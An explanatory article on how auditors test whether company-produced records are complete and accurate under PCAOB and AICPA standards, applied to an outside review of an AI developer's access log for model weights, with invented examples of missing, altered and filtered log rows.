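# How auditors test whether company-produced access logs are complete and accurate, and how the method applies to AI model weights

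## Why auditors do not take a company's own reports on trust

Auditors are independent accountants who check claims that a company's managers make about it. Much of their evidence comes from the company, such as lists of invoices, records of who entered a computer system, and spreadsheets that the finance team put together for the audit. Company-produced information is any report, list or data that the audited company makes and the auditor uses as evidence. Auditors also call it "information produced by the entity" (IPE) or "information produced by the company" (IPC). Before relying on this information, an auditor has to find out whether it is complete and accurate.

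Outsiders checking an AI company's security face the same problem. Suppose a developer says that only approved staff accessed the weights of its newest model, and offers an access log as proof. The log may well be correct, but the developer's systems wrote it, and its staff stored it and ran the query that produced the file. An outsider can search the file for unfamiliar names, but can't tell from it whether any names are missing.

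### Financial audits and SOC 2 reports

In a financial audit, an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether a company's financial statements present its finances fairly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it alone. A bank's letter about an account balance, sent directly to the auditor, is therefore more reliable than the company's own cash ledger. For many facts, no outsider holds a record, so the company's report is the main evidence. The standard then requires the auditor to test either the report or the controls behind it.

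A SOC 2 report covers a service company's controls over security and related matters. A control is a rule or mechanism such as requiring a manager's approval before an engineer gets access to a server. Pierce (2026) explains in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* that an independent accounting firm, called the service auditor, issues the report, and that software companies and data centers are usually asked for one while trying to win a customer. A "Type 2" report covers both how the company designed its controls and how they worked over a period of time. According to US Department of Labor (2022) material on cybersecurity in health benefit plans, such a report includes a description of the company's system and a written assertion by its management. The service auditor's opinion is the outside check on that assertion, but the service auditor also depends on information the company produces. To check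 whether departing employees lost their access on time, for instance, the auditor needs a list of those employees, which comes from the company.

The PCAOB staff's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) explains what can go wrong when an auditor does not check whether a company's data is reliable. To check the buildings and machinery a company bought during the year, an auditor works from the company's list of purchases. If nobody has tested whether the list is complete, the auditor may be unable to detect errors or fictitious purchases, however carefully he or she examines the items on it. Wrong data about pension plan members can likewise hide a misstatement in the pension balance.

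Audit firms often fail to test company data sufficiently. When PCAOB inspectors see a deficiency, they first notify the firm through a comment form. About 17% of the comment forms from each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles described insufficient testing of the accuracy and completeness of company data and similar reports, or of the controls over them. This figure is a share of comment forms, not of all audits.

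Auditors need not suspect a company of lying to check its reports, because an employee can hand over a faulty report in good faith. BDO's *Understanding and Managing Information Produced by the Entity in Audits*, a guide from an accounting firm, explains that a report may draw on the wrong data source, its programming may combine figures that should be kept separate, or the person who runs it may choose the wrong settings. Spreadsheets prepared by hand carry an added risk, because anyone with access to the file could change a formula.

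### Model weights and the record of access to them

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies them can run the model, benefit from the developer's spending on data, computing power and research, and use the model for purposes the developer would have refused. Governments, the public and the developer's investors therefore have an interest in who accesses the files. Because copying leaves the original in place, a log entry may be one of the few signs of a theft.

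It makes sense to ask for an access log because weights are files. A company can keep them on a limited number of secured servers, where software can in principle record each attempt to read them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights with the research ideas behind a model, which no system could fully log because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

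A breach at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies, shows how a company's account of who reached its model files can change. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone had used its internal credentials without authorization. Its first notice reported no detected access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news article. On November 9, the company published an update saying that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported. A customer who had treated the October notice as final would have been wrong for a month. By the time of the update, there had also been a second breach, through a cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers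 stole data, billing info during October breaches*, adds that Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, heard only on November 6 that the attackers might have accessed customer data. These articles do not explain why the first notice differed from the update, or suggest that anyone falsified a record.

Records other than access logs can also be incomplete. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report finding gaps in the transcripts of AI agents' work that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set.

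A weight-access log records which people, programs and accounts read, copied or moved model weights. Each row describes one event. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* reproduces a list from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of what such a row should establish: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people and objects involved.

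Take an invented example. A developer gives an outside reviewer, a person or body independent of it, a log of access to one model's weights for July to September, a period of 92 days. When the developer exports it correctly, this invented log has 50,000 rows, or about 543 a day. One of them might look like this:

| Part of the row | Entry in the invented log |
|---|---|
| Time | August 14, 02:13:07 UTC |
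| Identity | the account of an approved engineer |
| Action | copy |
| Object | one file of the model's weights |
| Result | allowed |

Systems can log refusals too, so the result in the last field determines whether a row is evidence that a barrier worked or, if the result is "allowed", that somebody obtained the file.

### Completeness and accuracy

Auditors rarely test every item. They select some from the population, which is the full set of items or events that could be tested. For the reviewer in the invented example, the population should be every access to the model's weights in the 92 days. The reviewer uses the rows in the log to represent those accesses, which is sound only if the log is complete and accurate.

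A record is complete if it includes everything that belongs in it. It is accurate if its details about each item are correct and each item really occurred. (Financial auditors often treat whether an item occurred separately, under the name "existence or occurrence".) A log can fail in at least four ways. The example log and the cases that follow are invented.

A log is incomplete if it omits an event that it should record. For example, a contractor's account copies a weight file on August 14, but the log given to the reviewer has no row for it. The log's 49,999 rows are all accurate, so the reviewer could verify every one without discovering the omission.

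A log can name the wrong person. Suppose a row shows that an approved engineer read the weights, but a colleague without approval had borrowed the engineer's password. The number of rows, the time, the action and the object are all correct. Shared accounts cause the same problem even when nobody borrows a password, because the row identifies an account that six people may use. An earlier version of the NIST requirement, which CSF Tools' *03.03.02* quotes, addressed this problem by requiring organizations to be able to trace each user's actions to that user alone, so that they could hold the user accountable.

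*An altered time.* If an engineer's approval expired on August 31 but the engineer read the weights on September 3, someone can make the access look approved by changing its logged date to August 30. Wrong times can also be accidental, caused by a badly set clock or a mix-up of time zones. Near the start or end of a period, a wrong time can make the log incomplete as well as inaccurate. If a clock runs half an hour fast, an access at 23:50 on September 30 is stamped October 1 and is missing from the July to September log.

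A row in the log shows that a routine backup program read the weights on the night of July 20, but no backup ran that night. Somebody added the row to explain away a large data transfer that the network staff had noticed. This is a failure of accuracy, because the log contains an event that never occurred.

If the same log lacked the contractor's row and contained the false backup row, it would again have exactly 50,000 rows, so the total would be correct despite the two errors.

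How much each failure matters depends on the claim. An auditor who suspects a company of inflating its sales worries most about entries that should not be in the books. The developer claims that only approved people accessed the weights, and a single unrecorded access could make that false, so the reviewer worries most about missing entries. Wrong names are almost as serious, because a stranger's access recorded under an approved name looks like permitted access.

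### Recorded, kept and exported

A row may be missing because the system never recorded the event, because the record was later altered or deleted, or because the export, the file the reviewer receives, left it out. People easily confuse these three causes.

Logging software records only the events it is set to record, and only on machines where it is switched on. Suppose the invented developer logs every access on its main storage servers, but an engineer keeps a second copy of the weights on a test machine with no logging. Any access to that copy will be missing from the log, even if the developer protects and exports the log perfectly. Recording can also introduce a wrong name, because the system records the account that logged in, and someone other than its owner may be using it.

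Rows can be lost or changed after a system records them. A log administrator, meaning a person or account able to change what a system logs, how long it keeps the log or what the log contains, could delete or edit a row. The storage settings might also erase every row after 60 days. If the invented developer ran its export on October 1 with that setting, the oldest row left would date from August 2, and all of July would be missing even though no one meant any harm. Restricting who can make such changes falls under a company's IT general controls, which cover access to its systems and how those systems are changed and run.

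The export can go wrong even when the stored log is perfect. An employee who runs the query might choose September 29 as the last day, or apply a filter that keeps people's accounts but leaves out those used by programs. The reviewer's file would then be missing rows that are still in the source system, where the events were first recorded.

The three invented faults compare as follows:

| Invented fault | Did the system record the event? | Did the record stay unaltered? | Did the export include it? |
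|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights sits on a test machine with no logging | No | There was no record to keep | There was no record to export |
| Storage settings erase rows after 60 days | Yes | No | No, since the row had gone |
| A filter leaves out the accounts of programs | Yes | Yes | No |

A good answer to one question therefore does not answer the others. A developer might keep its log in storage that nobody can edit. This is strong protection against later tampering, but it does not correct a name that was wrong when it was recorded, or add the missing records from a test machine that never sent any. Similarly, an export that matches the stored log row for row shows little beyond the accuracy of the export. In the invented example, a correct export contains 50,000 rows, but people or software could have accessed the weights more than 50,000 times between July and September.

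It is also useful to distinguish the causes because they have different remedies, even though they look the same to a reviewer, who sees a file with missing rows in each case. If a filter caused the gap, the developer can rerun the query and recover the rows within the hour. If the storage settings erased the rows, they may survive in a backup or in a copy that another system received before the deletion. If no system logged the access, there is nothing to restore, and a reviewer who suspects such an access has to look for traces of it in another record, such as the network's count of how much data left the machine.

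## What auditing standards require of company-produced information

AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, covers financial audits, so it does not bind an AI developer or an outsider who checks the developer's weight-access log. Its rules are still a good place to start, because they divide the question of whether to trust a company's records into smaller ones: how reliable the source is, whether the record is accurate and complete, whether it is detailed enough, and what to do when another record contradicts it.

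### How the standard ranks evidence

Paragraph .08 of the PCAOB's standard makes four general comparisons. Evidence from a knowledgeable outside source, such as the bank's letter, is more reliable than evidence that comes only from inside the company. The company's own information is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained through someone else. An original document is more reliable than a photocopy, a scan or a file converted to electronic form, because the reliability of a converted version depends on the controls over the conversion.

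Suppose that, in the invented example, one of the developer's employees exports the 50,000 rows to a spreadsheet and emails it to the reviewer. The file does poorly on every comparison because the developer is its only source, nobody has tested the controls over it, the reviewer received it secondhand, and the spreadsheet was converted from the stored log. The reviewer could get more reliable evidence before checking any rows, for instance by asking another company that holds a copy of the log to send it directly.

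Under paragraph .05, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so a reviewer who doubts a three-month log gains little from a full year of the same log. Assurances from the developer's staff are not enough either, because under paragraph .17 an auditor cannot conclude that a control works just by asking employees about it.

The preference for originals is hard to apply to electronic records. When the PCAOB was revising AS 1105, some commenters pointed out that no original document exists if a customer's computer sends an order straight into a company's system. The PCAOB kept the old wording because the list only gives examples of what can affect reliability. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve the PCAOB's standards, published this reasoning in *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024). An access log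 has no paper original either, and the closest equivalent is the entry as the source system first wrote it, before anyone exported, merged or reformatted it.

### The choice in paragraph .10

Paragraph .10 requires auditors to test either the accuracy and completeness of company-produced information or the controls over its accuracy and completeness. It also requires them to evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

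A reviewer can test either the information or the controls over it, and each option has drawbacks. In the invented example, a reviewer who tests the information might compare rows in the log with another record of the same accesses. The result would support only that file, so the reviewer would have to repeat the work if the developer handed over a second log in January, covering October to December. A reviewer who tests controls would instead examine who was able to change the logging settings during the 92 days, and whether anyone did. Good controls can support many reports from the same system, but only for the time the controls were working. If the developer had left the logging settings open to all its engineers for a week in August, the reviewer would need other evidence for that week.

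Where applicable, the controls to test include IT general controls and automated application controls. Automated application controls are checks built into a program, such as a routine that blocks an export if its row count differs from that of the stored log. Several commenters on the revision feared that this wording would require auditors to test IT controls every time. The regulator replied in the SEC notice that information can be reliable enough for an audit without tested and effective controls. It added that other PCAOB standards describe situations in which the quality of the evidence usually does depend on controls, particularly when a company creates, records, processes or reports a large amount of the relevant information electronically.

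A weight-access log is an extreme case of this. Software writes every row, and there is no delivery note or signed invoice to compare it with. A reviewer who followed the reasoning of the financial standards would therefore be wary of testing only the file, and would want to know something about the controls even if every row passed.

The duty to judge precision and detail is easy to overlook because a correct report can still be too coarse for the test. For example, if the invented developer provided a table of daily totals instead of the log (543 accesses on one day, 561 on the next), every total could be right and no day missing, yet the table wouldn't show whether an unapproved person read the weights. A log that named the server but not the file would be nearly as unhelpful if the server also held harmless data. Under paragraph .07, the relevance of information also depends partly on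 whether it is broken down finely enough for the purpose of the test.

Whether a log is complete also depends on what the auditor uses it for. A log of the hypothetical developer's main storage servers could record all access to those servers and still be incomplete as evidence of access to the weights, because it would omit access to the copy on the test machine.

### When two records disagree

Paragraph .29 applies when an auditor finds records that contradict each other or doubts that some information is reliable. The auditor must then do whatever work is necessary to resolve the matter and must determine whether it affects other parts of the audit.

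Suppose the invented log shows one copy of a weight file on August 14, but the network records show that enough data for three copies left the same machine that day. Based on the ranking in paragraph .08, the reviewer might trust the record that the developer had less power to alter, but the ranking alone would not explain the extra traffic. It could be an unrelated dataset, a transfer that failed and restarted, or two copies missing from the log. Paragraph .29 requires the reviewer to find out which of these happened.

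If the log did miss two copies, that could affect much of the reviewer's other work. The reviewer may already have used the same log to confirm that departed staff had stopped accessing the weights, and that conclusion would also be in doubt.

Under the standard, auditors do not have to be experts in detecting forgeries. But if there are signs that a document is not authentic, or that someone changed its terms without telling the auditor, paragraph .09 requires the auditor to change the planned procedures or add new ones.

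### Outside information that passes through the company

Some of the evidence a company gives its auditor originally came from outside the company, such as a customer's purchase order, a carrier's shipping details or a bank's list of payments received. The company could have changed this information before giving the auditor an electronic copy, so the copy is not equivalent to evidence the auditor gets directly from the source. Before the 2024 revision, the PCAOB's standards had no specific requirement for this kind of evidence.

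Paragraph .10A now fills the gap by requiring the auditor to understand where the information came from and how the company received, kept and processed it, including what changes the company made. The auditor must then either test whether the company modified the information and evaluate the effect of any changes, or test the controls over receiving, keeping and processing it. The rule applies to audits of fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so a company that uses the calendar year first falls under it in the audit of its 2026 accounts.

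According to the SEC notice, an auditor can look for modifications by comparing the company's version with what the company originally received, or with information the auditor obtains directly from the outside source. Converting dates from European to American format does not make the information less reliable, but deleting entries or altering a customer's details or an amount does, whether or not the change was intentional. In an access log, consistently converting times from one time zone to another would be similarly harmless. Removing accounts used by programs would be a deletion, even if the aim was to make the file easier to read.

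In July 2025 the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents audit firms, asked the regulator to postpone the new paragraph .10A. The CAQ's *Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date* (2025) argued that the requirement was not clear enough for firms to implement successfully without written guidance or an amendment.

The PCAOB kept the date and issued guidance. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), published that September, creates an exception for low-risk cases. An auditor weighs the risk that the accounts contain a material error, the importance of the information to the audit, and the results of other audit work. If the auditor concludes that there is at most a remote possibility that someone modified the information in a way that makes it unreliable, the PCAOB will not treat the lack of separate testing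 as a violation. The auditor must still understand the information's source and the company's process. The exception applies to the PCAOB's inspections and enforcement and does not change the text of paragraph .10A.

The PCAOB staff's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information Provided by the Company* (October 2025) illustrates the exception with suppliers' invoices. A company has many small expenses, spread over many suppliers with no ties to it, and stores the suppliers' PDF invoices as they arrive. The auditor skips the separate test because they consider the risk low and no single invoice important.

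### The bank-feed example

The same guidance has an example in which the auditor does need to test. An auditor wants to know whether the sales in a company's accounts took place. The risk of a material error is moderate, and the auditor has identified no risk of fraud. The auditor plans to use software to compare every settled sale with customers' payments. The company supplies the payment data, which it receives daily through an automated feed from its bank. Its accounting system converts the feed into another format and stores it.

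Comparing the sales with the payments doesn't show whether the payment data is reliable. If an employee or a conversion fault had added payments to match sales that never happened, the two lists would still agree. Because the company also processes the payment data, the auditor in the example concludes that the data needs its own test.

The PCAOB staff describe two ways to do this. In Scenario A, the auditor compares some of the payments with the bank's monthly statements and finds no differences. The company downloads these statements from the bank's website, so they also reach the auditor through the company, but the auditor can use them because their reliability was already evaluated during the audit of the company's cash. In Scenario B, the auditor tests the company's controls over receiving, converting and storing the feed and finds them effective. Either approach is enough for the auditor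 to rely on the payment data, and the auditor may combine the two.

In Scenario A, the auditor selects payments from the company's data and looks for each one in the bank's record. This test can expose a payment that the company invented or altered, but not one it left out, because an auditor cannot select an item that isn't in the list. The test therefore suits an auditor who worries about fictitious sales. A reviewer of a weight-access log worries more about missing rows, and would have to select events from the outside record and look for them in the developer's file.

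### Which rule would fit a cloud provider's log

AI developers often rent storage and computers from cloud providers. Suppose the hypothetical developer stores its weights with one of them, whose software records each access. The developer downloads the records and gives them to the reviewer. No auditing standard covers this situation, so what follows is an analogy with financial audits.

A cloud provider's access log resembles the bank feed in that an outside company made the record and the developer passed it on. The difference is that a bank records every payment into an account whether or not the customer wants it to, while a cloud customer can often choose which kinds of access the provider logs and how long it keeps the entries. If the invented developer had turned off the logging of reads, the provider's record would contain no reads even though nobody had altered it. Paragraph .10A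 deals with changes to information after the company receives it, so an auditor who tested only for those changes would not learn that the logging of reads was off.

A cloud provider is also closer to what auditors call a service organization, a company that carries out part of another company's operations, such as a payroll processor. A footnote to AS 1105 refers auditors who use information from a service organization to a different standard, AS 2601. The PCAOB decided not to cover such information when it wrote paragraph .10A, although one commenter had asked how the paragraph fits with AS 2601. In its 2024 explanation, the PCAOB pointed to a separate project on service organizations that might lead to changes in AS 2601.

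Under AS 2601, an auditor can use a service auditor's report on the provider but must still judge how much evidence it gives. The PCAOB staff suggest checking whether the report covers the controls relevant to the information in question, what it excludes, and how much time has passed since the period it covers. They also point to controls that the report assumes the customer operates. For a developer's cloud log, these would include the developer's choice of logging settings, so a clean report on the provider would be of little use until the reviewer had also examined those settings.

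If the developer merges the provider's records with its own, or runs a query that keeps only the accesses it considers relevant, the result is much more like company-produced information than an unaltered file would be, and paragraph .10 is the closest model.

| What happens to the invented cloud log | Closest financial rule | What the reviewer would test |
|---|---|---|
| The provider creates and stores the record | AS 2601 | The provider's controls, and the logging settings the developer chose |
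| The developer downloads the record and passes it on | AS 1105, paragraph .10A | Whether the developer changed or removed anything |
| The developer filters the record or merges it with others | AS 1105, paragraph .10 | Whether the new report is accurate, complete and detailed enough |

AS 2601 is probably the best fit for the provider's part, because the provider runs the storage on the developer's behalf. It does not replace the other two, since all three things can happen to a single log. A reviewer who obtained the record directly from the provider would avoid the problems in the lower two rows but would still have to ask about the settings.

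### Examinations and reviews

In the United States, an accountant who reports on something other than financial statements, such as a company's security controls, usually follows the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to the AICPA, these standards apply to engagements that do not have to follow PCAOB standards. Most outside checks of a company's security would fall into this group. Section AT-C 205 covers examinations, and AT-C 210 covers reviews.

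An examination gives reasonable assurance, the same level as a financial audit, and SOC 2 engagements are examinations. A review gives limited assurance. The accountant relies mainly on questions and analysis, and concludes whether the information needs any material changes. The choice of words can mislead outsiders. "Independent accountants reviewed our access log" may sound like a thorough check, but to an accountant it describes the weaker kind of engagement. (An outside reviewer, in the ordinary sense of the word, may do work of either depth.)

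The existing rules for examinations resemble paragraph .10. *AT-C 205 Assertion-Based Examination Engagements*, a chapter of a 2023 practitioners' guide, lists evaluating the reliability of the entity's information among the section's topics. Mondaq's *What Companies Need to Know About Moving to SSAE No. 18*, an article on the change to the present standards, explains that for SOC reports the auditor has to make sure evidence from the service company is accurate, complete and detailed enough for the audit. Earlier standards were less definite about this, and the article warned companies that auditors might ask for more documents to support the evidence they received.

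In February 2026 the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed a revision that would make the difference between examinations and reviews explicit. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, a Journal of Accountancy article by AICPA staff, describes the proposal. In an examination, the accountant would have to obtain evidence that information is accurate and complete, and evaluate whether it is precise and detailed enough. A review would require neither, though the accountant would still evaluate whether the evidence is relevant and reliable, with significantly less work. The proposal also replaces the term "review evidence" with "evidence", because the board considers that a review needs less evidence, not a different kind.

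The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which writes the standards for government audits in the United States, supported the board's approach to examinations but objected to how it had drafted the rule for reviews. GAO (2026) noted that paragraph 17 of the proposed AT-C 210, which requires reviewers to evaluate the information they use as evidence, mirrors paragraph 29 of the proposed AT-C 205. Accountants might therefore do as much work for a review as for an examination, contrary to the board's intent. GAO also found that paragraph 17 overlaps with other parts of AT-C 210, and asked the board to reconsider the wording.

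RSM, an accounting firm, was less concerned than GAO. In its answers on the AICPA's *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), it accepted paragraph 17 because accountants already have to step back and evaluate their evidence at the end of a review, and the paragraph would have them do some of this earlier. RSM did ask the board to confirm that the paragraph creates no new duty to document the evaluation. GAO's concern seems more serious, since an accountant who reads two nearly identical requirements has little reason to guess that one calls for much less work.

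None of this is in force yet. The proposed rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after June 15, 2029, and accountants could adopt them earlier, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*. That date is based on the board issuing the final standard by the end of June 2027.

If the board adopts the proposal, the choice between a review and an examination will matter a great deal for a log of access to model weights. Suppose the invented developer hired an accounting firm to review its statement that only approved people accessed the weights. The firm could ask staff about the log and look for odd patterns in its 50,000 rows, without having to obtain evidence that the log was complete. A review would therefore help least with the outsider's main worry, which is that rows are missing. Commenting on another part of the proposal, GAO said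 that if a review does not give enough assurance, the accountant should perform an examination, which is probably the right answer here too.

Outside the United States, many auditors follow the international standard on audit evidence, ISA 500, or a national version of it. The version issued by Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB) requires the auditor to evaluate whether company-produced information is "sufficiently reliable for the auditor's purposes". This includes obtaining evidence about its accuracy and completeness "as necessary in the circumstances". This wording leaves more to the auditor's judgment than paragraph .10 of AS 1105, which calls for a test of the information or of the controls over it.

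### What inspectors find

The comment-form figure given earlier, about 17% in each of the 2021 and 2022 inspection cycles, predates paragraph .10A, so it reflects failures to meet older, more basic duties.

According to PCAOB staff, some auditors selected items to test from a company's list without sufficiently checking that the list was complete, even for accounts with a significant risk of error. Others did not test data from outside the accounting system, such as estimates of oil and gas reserves. The staff also "repeatedly observed" auditors using a company's reports to predict its revenue and comparing the prediction with the recorded revenue without assessing whether the reports were reliable. If the reports are wrong in the same way as the accounts, the two figures can match even though both are wrong.

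Another failure concerned reports that a company's staff use to carry out a control. Each month, a manager at the invented developer might check and sign a list meant to show everyone with access to the weights. An auditor might collect three signed lists and conclude that the control works. But the manager can only question names that are on the list, so if the system omits contractors, the manager could check it carefully every month and never notice that they were missing. The auditor has to test the controls over the list as well as the manager's check.

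Auditors also made mistakes with information from service organizations. One used data from the record keeper of a company's benefit plan without doing anything to establish that it was accurate and complete. Another relied on a service auditor's report but did not test the controls described in the report as the company's responsibility. A reviewer who accepted a cloud provider's SOC 2 report without checking the developer's logging settings would be making the same mistake as the second auditor.

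The 17% is a share of comment forms, so it leaves out audits in which inspectors found nothing wrong. Suppose inspectors examined 200 audits and wrote 100 comment forms, 17 of them about company data. Even if each of those 17 forms came from a different audit, only 8.5% of the inspected audits would have received such a comment, and the rate among uninspected audits could be different.

A comment form is also an early step, and only some of the deficiencies later appear in Part I.A of the published inspection report. That part covers deficiencies so significant that inspectors believe the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. A deficiency does not mean that the company's data was wrong, since the auditor may have skipped the test on a report that was complete and accurate.

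*Information Produced by the Entity for Use as Audit Evidence*, a guide from Hong Kong's audit regulator, the AFRC, also criticizes auditors for relying on company information without sufficiently testing its accuracy and completeness. It singles out computer-generated reports, which include access logs.

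## Testing how a log export was produced

A computer-generated report depends on its source data, report logic and parameters, to use the terms in *IUC & IPE Audit Procedures*, a guide from the accounting firm Linford & Co. Source data is the underlying information, usually in a database. Report logic is the code or formulas that extract this data and arrange it into a report. Parameters are the settings someone chooses for a particular run, such as dates and filters.

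In the invented example, the source data is the developer's stored record of accesses to the weights. The report logic is the query that turns this record into rows for the reviewer, and the parameters are the model, dates and accounts that an employee selects before running the query. The exported file can look normal even if one of these is wrong, so auditors examine how the company made the file as well as its contents.

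### What can go wrong in an access-log export

The employee may export from the wrong source system. CloudTrail, a service from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), records activity in customers' accounts. Its most convenient report, the event history, is on by default. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* explains that this report contains only "management events", such as the creation or deletion of a resource. Reading a stored file is a "data event", which the event history leaves out. An employee who downloaded the event history as evidence of who read the weights would hand over an unaltered record that contained none of those reads. A search of the event history is also limited to one account, one geographic region and the past 90 days. The invented log covers 92 days, so even an export made the moment September ended would lack July 1 and 2.

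Two logs of the same storage can also contain different details. According to AWS, the server access logs for its storage service, S3, include file sizes and failed attempts to authenticate, which CloudTrail leaves out. But only CloudTrail offers digital signatures or hashing to check whether anyone has changed the log files. A reviewer who wants file sizes and a way to detect tampering may need both logs.

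Report logic can lose fields or whole rows. If a query leaves out the result of each access, the reviewer can't tell successful reads from refused ones. GAO's *Assessing Data Reliability* (2019), a guide for government auditors, recommends checking for truncated fields. If file names are cut off after 40 characters, a weight file could look the same as a harmless file beside it. A query may also combine the log with another table, such as a staff directory, to add people's names. One common way of combining tables keeps only the rows that have a match in both. If the invented developer deleted a contractor from its directory in August, all the contractor's accesses, including those from July, could disappear from the export.

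People can apply a filter without knowing it. According to AWS's *View event history*, the event history page opens with a filter that hides read-only events until the user clears it. Date settings can also leave out records. Moschella's *SOC 2 Challenges* gives the example of a report for a January-to-December audit that stops at October 31.

Time zone errors are harder to notice. The AWS command for searching the event history treats start and end times as UTC. Suppose an employee in California enters midnight on July 1 and midnight on October 1, intending local time. California is seven hours behind UTC in summer, so the export runs from 5 p.m. local time on June 30 to 5 p.m. on September 30. It includes seven extra hours at the start and omits the last seven hours of the intended period, so the number of rows may hardly change.

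Some systems limit the number of rows in a file. The event history puts up to 200,000 events in one download and then offers additional files. The invented log would fit in one file, but if a log had 250,000 events and the employee downloaded only the first file, a fifth of the events would be missing.

Someone can also change the file after exporting it. Problems that auditors commonly meet include Excel exports that people have filtered, edited or overwritten without leaving a trace, according to BDO's *IT Audit Considerations for Information Produced by the Entity (IPE)*.

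### Standard reports, custom queries and spreadsheets

The amount of testing depends partly on who wrote the report logic. Schneider Downs' *Information Produced by the Entity (IPE) 101*, another accounting firm's guide, calls a report standard if nobody has changed it since the software vendor supplied it. The guide lets auditors treat a standard report as complete and accurate without further tests if they confirm the date of the last change. It also tells auditors to obtain the settings for every kind of report.

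This is too lenient for access logs. An auditor can use the date of the last change to confirm that the company has not altered the report's logic, but not that the report suits the audit's purpose. For example, CloudTrail's event history is a vendor's report, and it would omit every read of the weights even if the company had not altered the logic.

A company can also edit a vendor's report or write its own query. Schneider Downs calls an edited report custom, and expects the company to have tested and approved the changes. An ad hoc report comes from a query, and possibly nobody but its writer has ever read that query. An export for an outside reviewer will often be of this kind, because the developer may never have needed such a report before. (If an auditor tested a report in an earlier year and nobody has changed it since, some of that work may still count.)

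Spreadsheets that people have typed or edited by hand are the weakest evidence. Linford & Co describes a company that is asked for all changes to an application and sends a word-processor document listing three. The auditor may reject the list because it did not come from the application, could omit changes and has no supporting detail. Sometimes a manual list is the only possible record, as in Moschella's example of a list of employees who hold physical keys. An auditor can probably use that list if the company shows that only appropriate staff can edit it. A manual list is rarely the only possible record of access to model weights, since software records the events. A reviewer who receives an edited spreadsheet should ask for the original export and repeat the edits.

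### Finding the source and reading the query

An auditor should start by finding out where the data come from, because later tests can all pass even if the data came from the wrong source. BDO advises identifying the system that generates the report, the systems that feed it, and any tools that people use on it afterwards. In the invented example, storage servers might send their records to a central log store, which copies them overnight to a data warehouse, where an employee runs the query. Any of these transfers could fail or copy only part of the data.

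Learning this path can reveal a wrong source or an unreliable copy, but not a bad filter. Much of the explanation also comes from the developer's own staff, and GAO warns that information from officials of the audited agency may be biased. The auditor should therefore also look at system documents and test the data.

The auditor next obtains the query and settings used to produce the export. GAO recommends asking for the code behind any extract and comparing it with the original request. Schneider Downs considers three parts of a query most important in SQL, a common language for querying databases. SELECT lists the columns, FROM names the tables, and WHERE sets the conditions a row must meet. An auditor can look for missing fields in SELECT, a wrong source in FROM, and filters and date limits in WHERE.

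An auditor who reads the query can't tell whether the company used it to make the file, and also misses problems that depend on the data. Suppose the query selects rows labeled "Model A", but one group of the invented developer's servers labels the same model "A-Europe". The query looks right but omits every access to the model on those servers. Schneider Downs adds that queries can quickly become complicated, which is why auditors rely on this method less often.

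### Screenshots, observation and reruns

Companies often use a screenshot to show auditors which settings they used to run a report. The screenshot can reveal a wrong date or filter, but Uplink, a software vendor, points out that the company might have supplied a different report from the one shown. An employee could take a screenshot of the correct settings, run the report again with other settings, and send the second file by mistake or on purpose. The screenshot is also company-produced information, since an employee decides when to take it and what to include.

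The auditor can link the exported file to the settings that produced it by watching the employee enter the dates, run the query, save the result and send it. Uplink suggests that the employee could record the screen during these steps instead. If the recording stops before the file is sent, the employee could still replace the file.

Moschella treats watching the export as a fallback when neither a screenshot nor a copy of the query will work. This saves everyone time in an ordinary SOC 2 test, but one missing row could matter in a log of access to model weights, so it makes sense for the auditor to watch the export even if a screenshot is available.

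Observation has limits too. Under paragraph .16 of the PCAOB standard, it provides evidence only about the moment it takes place, and people may act differently when watched. The auditor may also miss what is not on the screen. For example, if the employee's account lacks permission to see part of the log, the database could leave out those rows without warning.

Alternatively, the auditor can rerun the report and check that the new report agrees with the original. The PCAOB calls this reperformance, which means independently carrying out a procedure that company staff originally performed. Armanino, an accounting firm, recommends a rerun if the system does not allow a screenshot.

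Rerunning the query can expose rows that someone deleted or edited after the export, or show that the file came from a different query. It will miss an error in the query itself, because the same filter will remove the same rows again. The results can also differ without tampering, because some log records arrive late and storage settings may have erased others between the two runs.

### Counting and tracing rows

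Schneider Downs and Armanino both recommend comparing the row count shown on the system's screen with the number of rows in the exported file. This catches an interrupted download or a row limit but not a filter, because the system applies the filter before counting the rows.

To detect a filter that left records out of the report, the auditor needs a separate count of all the records in the source system that belong in it. GAO recommends comparing the number of records received with the agency's own totals. In the invented example, the reviewer would ask the employee to count all accesses to the model from July 1 to September 30, with no other conditions, and would watch the query run. Counts by day and by account type take little extra work and help locate any missing records.

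Even a full count can miss errors that cancel out, such as the time-zone error, which could replace 150 events with 150 others.

Auditors therefore trace individual items. As in the bank-feed example, tracing rows from the file to the source can expose false or wrong entries but not missing ones. To find missing records, GAO recommends tracing from the source to the file.

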